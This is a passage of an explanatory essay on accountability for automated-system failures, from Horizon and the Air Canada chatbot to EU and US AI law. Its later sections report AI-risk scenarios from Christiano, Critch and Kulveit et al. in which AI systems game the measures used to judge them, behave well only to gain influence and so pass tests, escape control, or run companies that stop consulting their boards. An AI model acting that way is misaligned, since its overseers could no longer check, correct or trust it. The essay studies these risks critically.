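In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. If the supervisor works seven hours, she has about a minute for each of her 400 approvals. The agency can record "human error", discipline her and leave the ten-page limit in place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019). The supervisor takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

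A person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may be partly at fault, even when others contributed to it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and that the software's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

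### Holding the organisation liable

A legal system can hold an organisation responsible without identifying an individual culprit. Employers are commonly liable for their employees' negligence, and manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if their staff were careful. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets a jury convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care. The jury must find that senior management played a substantial part in the breach, but it needn't find any one manager guilty.

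The philosopher Philip Pettit defends holding organisations themselves liable on moral grounds. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argues that an organisation able to weigh reasons and act on them can itself deserve blame. If only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange their work so that the group does harm and nobody is responsible for it.

Courts can apply the principle to AI without much difficulty. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

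This closes much of Matthias's gap for compensation but does less for diagnosis. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and an airline that pays C$812 has little financial reason to find out. Public bodies pay compensation with taxpayers' money, so the officials who designed a bad system may bear none of the cost.

### The Post Office and its computer

Liability doesn't help someone who can't prove that the software was wrong. From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that cash was missing, the Post Office pursued the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, based on evidence from a faulty computer system.

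The law had recently become more favourable to such evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, courts could not admit a computer document unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the rule, as the Post Office had wanted. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

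In principle, a defendant only has to show that the software may have malfunctioned, and the other side must then prove that it didn't. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, the evidence the defendant needs is usually inside a system they can't access. Sub-postmasters could show a court only the shortfalls themselves, which the Post Office presented as proof of theft.

A computer can also be very reliable overall but provide weak evidence in a particular prosecution. Suppose that in one year, 20 of 10,000 branches have a shortfall because somebody stole money, and 30 have one because of a software fault. The accounts are right in 99.7 per cent of branches, but 30 of the 50 people whom the Post Office might prosecute are innocent. The useful figure is the share of unexplained shortfalls caused by software faults, and a court that presumes the computer was working has no reason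 to ask for it.

In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 that cancelled most of the rest. The courts took about twenty years to reach a diagnosis that Fujitsu's engineers could have begun with their own fault records.

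### Was the presumption to blame?

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Post Office miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that no change to the presumption that computers work correctly would stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, because many defendants could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had disclosed the known faults.

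The older rule, section 69, might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), Britain's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working, although she was no computer expert. A Post Office employee might have given similar evidence about Horizon in good faith. Still, section 69 at least obliged prosecutors to ask whether the computer had been working, which might have stopped a prosecutor who had never considered the question, though not a dishonest one.

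Trained models make both rules less useful. The program that matched a man with a stranger's wages was operating exactly as its engineers had built it when it made that error. A court that asked only whether it had been "operating properly" would be told, truthfully, that it had.

### Reform in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to software-generated evidence, such as accounts or automated fraud alerts, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Probable Futures, a university research project, suggested three tiers of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also wanted the prosecution to carry the burden of proof.

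Peers then tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February 2026 amendment to bring back section 69. A second version, in March, would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Shami Chakrabarti, the Labour peer who proposed both, withdrew the second after the minister promised to deal with the problem through court rules. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot quoted a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He observed that criminal courts in both countries had continued to function.

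The promised rules may be narrow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), show that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. They approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts concern two existing sections on hearsay, one of which requires proof that information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. That would help if a clerk had typed the wrong figure, but apparently not if the software had altered a correct one. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, leave the hearsay rules unchanged, so the presumption that applied during the Horizon prosecutions is still in force.

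The Post Office is opposing appeals over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on branch computers. In June 2026 Flinders reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the chairman had explained that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture, and that other evidence might support the convictions. The government's advisory board on Horizon compensation called this a blatant conflict of interest. Missing records make the appeals harder to settle. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had to piece together how it worked.

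### Logs, reports and explanations in the European Union

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate whether people qualify for public benefits, assess their creditworthiness or select them for jobs. These systems must record events automatically, and both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough for the woman with the missing rent, provided the Act covers her agency's agent. An agent that only carries out payments might not be covered, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task.

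Suppliers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The rule guards against a common problem, which is that engineers can destroy evidence by repairing a system quickly. They can usually avoid this by saving a copy of the system before they change anything.

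People significantly affected by a high-risk system's output will be able to ask the organisation that used it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. The reporting and explanation duties depend on the same classification, so in practice they appear to be postponed too.

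The EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these developers called for a "root cause analysis" without describing how to do one.

Europeans already have some right to an explanation under data-protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data went into the assessment and how they were used, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. One acceptable way to explain the result was to tell her how different data would have changed it, which an engineer can find out by rerunning the case.

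### A presumption in the other direction

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the claimant proves an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

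Another provision covers complex cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or its causal role after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. For a sub-postmaster, such rules would have been nearly the reverse of English law, because they would have worked against the party that withheld its records.

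However, the directive would not have covered most of what sub-postmasters lost. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient injured by faulty software can claim under it, but someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm usually can't, unless the refusal makes her ill and she can prove it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in negligence claims, including those for purely financial loss or discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

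### American state laws

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions in 2024, but legislators have since postponed it and revisited its terms. California's privacy regulations are more settled. By 1 January 2027, businesses that let software replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care must tell people beforehand, explain the software's logic on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. California employers must also keep data from automated hiring tools for four years.

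These privacy rules apply to businesses, not state agencies. People who depend on an agency must rely on older rights to proper notice, which is how the home-care recipients in Arkansas won. The regulations also exclude software that only advises a human decision-maker, so a firm could avoid them by having staff actually review each recommendation.

Other state laws concern the most powerful models. Under California's SB 53, large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. These laws are about catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and kills someone, so a wrong benefit payment would not qualify.

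### Failures that never become an incident

Suppose the same agency underpays 200,000 families by £3 a week because of a software fault. No family is evicted as a result, and most never notice, but together they lose £31.2 million a year. The table compares this with the woman's loss of £900, assuming both systems count as high-risk in the EU.

| Duty | £900 sent to the wrong landlord | £3 a week missing from 200,000 payments |
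|---|---|---|
| EU logging, from December 2027 | Logs should exist if she complains within six months | Logs exist, but nobody has a reason to read them |
| EU incident reports | Probably not serious enough | Only if someone first shows a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| EU explanations | She can ask why the money went astray | Few families would ask, and the reasons given could look correct |
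| EU product liability | Not for the lost money alone | No |
| California's privacy rules | No, because they apply to businesses | No |
| State laws on powerful models | No | No |

Most of these duties begin when somebody notices a harm, so they do little for families who don't know they have lost anything. Compulsory investigation has the same weakness, because even an investigator with all the powers of the NTSB would have to wait for someone to report the harm.

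Airlines deal with this by analysing data from ordinary flights, which can reveal, for example, that crews are landing too fast at one airport before anyone has an accident. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their working lives. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, and the supplier does the monitoring itself. A supplier that only checked whether this month's payments resembled last month's would miss the missing £3, but staff who worked out 1,000 payments by hand from the benefit rules would find the same error repeatedly within the first morning.

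## Whether failures across a whole economy could go undiagnosed

Staff can find a missing £3 by hand because the benefit rules set the correct amount and the software can't affect their calculations. Some researchers argue that if AI ran enough of the economy and government, people would lose independent checks like this, and serious failures could last for decades. Their arguments are mostly forecasts about AI more capable than today's, so the evidence for and against them is indirect.

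### Christiano's failing measures

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the premise that trial and error works only for goals that people can measure fairly quickly. A campaign can test which message wins a person's vote, but it can't use the same method to find out whether that vote will help create the society the person wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful. Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, therefore expects institutions to get better at reaching easily measured goals and to neglect the rest.

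Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. The police use a system that tries policies and keeps the one that reduces reports the most. Better street lighting prevents 100 burglaries, so reports fall to 540. A longer reporting form prevents no burglaries, but fewer victims report them, so reports fall to 400 and the system keeps the form. Reported crime is a proxy target, like the cost of a patient's care.

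The town can catch this by surveying households, then tell the system to reduce the survey figure as well. Christiano thinks repairs like this will work for a while. But the system may next find ways to affect the survey, perhaps by making residents feel safer than they are. As such problems multiply, improving the measures becomes too complicated for people, so they hand that job to AI too. They must then judge the new system by something measurable, which brings back the original problem.

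Christiano's scenario therefore assumes that AI systems will be able to influence any measure people use to judge them. Many people would still sense that something was wrong and push for reform, but without knowing what to change. Experts would disagree, partly because people really would be getting richer, and most experts might never agree that things had gone wrong. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying.

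The second half of Christiano's essay describes a worse possibility, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour earns them more of it. A test of good behaviour can't identify these systems, since they would pass it. He also suggests that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning. The first unmistakable sign could be many automated systems failing together during a war or a natural disaster, when society is least able to recover.

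### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about companies that automate their management. Companies that don't automate fall behind, and the rest trade with one another faster and faster until they can produce materials, buildings and machines without any people. They stop using banks, which are too slow, and pay one another in digital currencies, so auditors have no paper trail to follow. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court, because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

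In another version, the banks automate as well and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the companies, so stricter countries relax theirs too. In each version, people become certain of what has gone wrong only once they depend on the companies to survive and can't stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

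Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, if one company refused to automate, its competitors would take its customers and the outcome would be the same. An investigator could examine each company in turn without finding one whose correction would have helped, so no company passes the but-for test, just as none of the three flags did in the benefits claimant's case. Critch therefore recommends examining the competitive pressure on all the companies as well as each company individually.

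Readers objected that the companies' AI must be faulty, because a well-designed automated manager would warn its board. Critch replied that the board might already have told the manager to stop consulting the directors, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but they fail to agree on it. In this version, the manager follows its instructions, and the directors have chosen not to know what it is doing.

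### Societies that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow decline that doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems couldn't run without people. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers who might refuse an order.

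If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people because they depend less on taxing them. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one with a large oil income. This suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change, at least while people still staff them.

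Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and pays 60 of them to workers. AI then raises output to 400, while labour's share falls to 20 per cent. Workers now receive 80 units, a third more than before, and every company's software may be doing exactly what its owner asked. But because workers receive a much smaller share of output, production depends much less on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. It would become "absolute" if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

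This account relies on the claims that the usual figures can look excellent throughout and that people who review the government's AI may need more AI to do it. A caseworker can compare a payment with the benefit rules, but Kulveit and colleagues also point out that there is often no external standard for how well a whole society serves its members.

However, labour's share of output is easy to measure today. Kulveit and colleagues propose also measuring AI's share, how many major company decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision and how much popular entertainment people still create. Those figures would make the decline visible. It is harder to decide when the decline counts as a failure. A fall in labour's share from 60 to 20 per cent would not be illegal, and it might be welcome if everyone owned shares in the AI companies.

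Fixing a problem in one institution can also shift it to another. If a government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates how many years such a decline would take, using a simulation rather than data about real institutions.

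### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) makes a narrower claim and tries to test it. Niu thinks that AI which searches files, ranks the results and drafts decisions gives a modern official the same problem as Chinese emperors, who had the final decision on everything but couldn't read everything. Under the Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried urgent reports came to control which ones the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved it. An official can approve an AI's draft in a moment, but checking it means doing the work again. Fewer errors may then become public, even if just as many occur, because the organisation absorbs them internally.

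To test this, Niu compared ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu used each country's score on a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1, to predict whether the AI Incident Database would record any incident there the following year. The database relies on public reports. When a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance of a recorded incident fell by about 10 percentage points, although this result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10). In a second model, which estimates odds, the same rise roughly halved the odds of a recorded incident. That result met the usual standard of significance (p < 0.05), but the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a fall of about 70 per cent. The index didn't predict the number of incidents per million people.

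Niu considers the pattern consistent with digital administrations keeping failures out of public view, but the pattern is weak evidence for that. The index measures online services, not the use of AI. The United Nations publishes it only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate measurements of it. The second model uses only six countries, because the other four had an incident either every year or never. The database also includes failures by private companies, and it isn't obvious why better online government services would keep those failures out of the news.

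Niu acknowledges that the data can't rule out the simpler explanation that well-run digital states have fewer failures. Random hand checks in each country could distinguish between the two explanations, but Niu's data include none.

Niu also cites Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, both in countries with advanced digital government, as failures that drew little attention while the harm grew. Robodebt fits only partly, because hundreds of people complained within months and officials, not software, misled the Ombudsman.

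Niu's proposed remedy would be useful even if the theory is wrong. An AI system that assembles a case file would also record what it found but left out, with a short reason for each omission. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the system had discarded payslips from small employers in hundreds of cases. The reviewer wouldn't need access to the model's internals.

### Would institutions have time to adapt?

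In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will spread fast enough to overwhelm institutions. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and changing organisations to use them. The last step is usually slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

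They also argue that people can control a system without understanding all of it. Engineers can limit its permissions, monitor it, and install safeguards that shut it down automatically. They expect more people's jobs to consist of specifying and supervising AI's work as it takes over more tasks. They think companies will have a commercial reason to keep control, because AI that nobody can control will usually make too many mistakes to be profitable.

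The American government's list of AI uses is some evidence that adoption is slow, since most of the uses with a stated stage had not got past the pilot. But slow adoption helps only if people find faults faster than institutions adopt the faulty methods. Suppose a faulty method spreads evenly through an economy over 40 years, and researchers need five years to discover the fault, about as long as the age problem in Britain's liver scheme took to reach The Lancet. By then, one institution in eight will have adopted the method. If the method spreads in five years instead, every institution will have adopted it by the time researchers discover the fault.

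A single institution can also change much faster than an economy, as Australia's welfare agency did when it automated its debt reviews. The commercial argument is weakest when a mistake harms someone other than the organization using the system. Hospitals kept using the health-risk score because it predicted costs accurately, even while it passed over sick patients.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out much of what people would do. The objection is mainly to the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the decline. In both, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which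 would be historically unusual.

Jedlička expects movements to form for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. Some people would grow attached to AI, while others would resent being pushed into using it. People also act on their interpretation of events, even if it is wrong. If enough depositors believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, expecting powerful AI could cause a sudden upheaval before the technology arrived. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

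It is fair to criticize the scenarios for saying little about conflict, but they do include resistance. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and governments that try to slow AI down. People in one of Critch's stories ask their governments to shut the companies down. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. All of them assume resistance would fail, mainly because anyone who slowed down would lose to a competitor, but they offer little evidence that it would always fail.

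People can also resist AI without correctly diagnosing what has failed. A panic can ruin a sound bank as easily as an insolvent one, and voters angry about lost jobs might ban a harmless system and keep a harmful one. Jedlička claims only that more outcomes are possible, not that the outcome will be better. But if countries do adopt AI at different speeds, investigators could learn from comparing the early adopters with countries that waited.

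### Opaque institutions that people have corrected

People have repeatedly found and corrected failures in national economies and large ministries, although nobody fully understands either, even without AI. One reader asked Critch why his story wouldn't apply equally to people trading with one another. Critch partly agreed, replying that many people already feel their employers use them for ends they don't share.

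Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public opinion. But the same history also supports the view that such failures can be diagnosed. The industry's advertising and lobbying couldn't change which patients developed lung cancer, and in 1950 researchers linked the disease to smoking by comparing patients' habits. Governments eventually acted, although this took decades and many smokers died in the meantime.

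Volkswagen's emissions fraud is closer to Christiano's scenario because it involved software that satisfied a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. The software in the company's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered that something was wrong without having to read the software. They put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The company admitted the deception in 2015.

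These cases show that people can correct institutions they don't understand, but not how often they succeed. The cases also date from a time when companies needed human customers and governments needed human voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to weaken.

### Can people still measure the results?

Christiano's scenario is least convincing for physical harm. An AI system that ran a city's water supply could falsify its own readings, but it couldn't easily stop residents from falling ill or a chemist from testing the tap water. Everyone would notice the endings of Critch's stories, in which food and water run out. It is much harder to establish whether a news service has informed or manipulated people, because a researcher would be asking the people it has influenced.

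Independent measurement can also decline through neglect. In October 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its usual survey-based unemployment figures because only about 17 per cent of the households it contacted were responding. For a time it estimated changes from tax and benefit records instead. AI didn't cause this, but if AI systems had been running the tax and benefit offices, the official figure would have depended on the systems whose effects it was meant to help measure.

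Governments could test Christiano's claim by having people measure a random sample of results every year without AI. Inspectors might visit 1,000 homes that an automated housing agency had recorded as repaired. Suppose they found 950 properly repaired in the first year and 700 five years later, while the agency's own figure rose from 95 to 99 per cent. That would support Christiano's claim, especially if less automated agencies showed no such gap. If the two figures stayed close as agencies automated more of their work, his claim would look less likely.

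### Do rival systems expose one another's errors?

Competition can uncover failures that regulators miss. Investors who bet against the German payments company Wirecard, and journalists at the Financial Times, questioned its accounts for years before it collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. During that time, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against the shares. AI could make such investigations much cheaper, and a company whose AI found a rival's fraud would have a good reason to expose it.

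However, rivals have no reason to expose a failure that benefits them all. Two shops whose pricing agents keep prices high would both lose money by exposing the arrangement. Critch's companies are in the same position, since each depends on trade with the others. Rivals that use similar models may also overlook the same errors, as happened in the tests of checking models. Kulveit and colleagues add that the systems meant to restrain one another can combine instead, as when a rich industry pays to weaken the rules that govern it.

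Regulators could study this by inventing companies and planting two kinds of error in their published records. Some errors would cheat a competitor, and others would benefit the whole industry at customers' expense. Regulators would then ask each company's AI to report anything of public concern. If the AI systems reported both kinds about equally often, rivalry would be a better safeguard than Critch fears. If they found both kinds but mainly reported the errors that cheat a competitor, his concern would be justified. If they found neither, the problem would be shared blind spots, and adding more competitors with similar models wouldn't help much.

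### Can people still act on what they find?

In Critch's stories people do reach the right diagnosis, but too late to use it. Robodebt is a small example of the same problem, since government lawyers had identified the legal fault before the scheme began. Amsterdam, by contrast, could easily abandon Smart Check while it was still a pilot. The important difference is how much an institution would lose by switching the system off, which usually grows as staff leave or lose their skills.

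An agency can measure how well its staff work without its software by suspending the software for a week each year, letting staff decide the claims, and counting how many payments are late or wrong. If the share rose from 2 per cent to 40 per cent over several years, the agency would be losing its ability to act on any future diagnosis, even if the software had worked perfectly throughout. Researchers could also record how long institutions take to correct a fault after someone publishes it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these delays should lengthen as institutions come to depend less on people, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that institutions should be able to keep them short.

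Whole countries are harder to test, but their laws provide some evidence. Critch predicts that countries with strict rules will relax them or fall behind. The European Union's decision in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI fits this prediction, but governments also postpone laws because technical standards aren't ready or companies need time to prepare. The evidence for Critch would be stronger if the EU postponed the rules again after those obstacles were gone and said it was doing so to keep up with competitors. If the rules take effect in December 2027 and regulators use them to stop a profitable system, that would be evidence against him.
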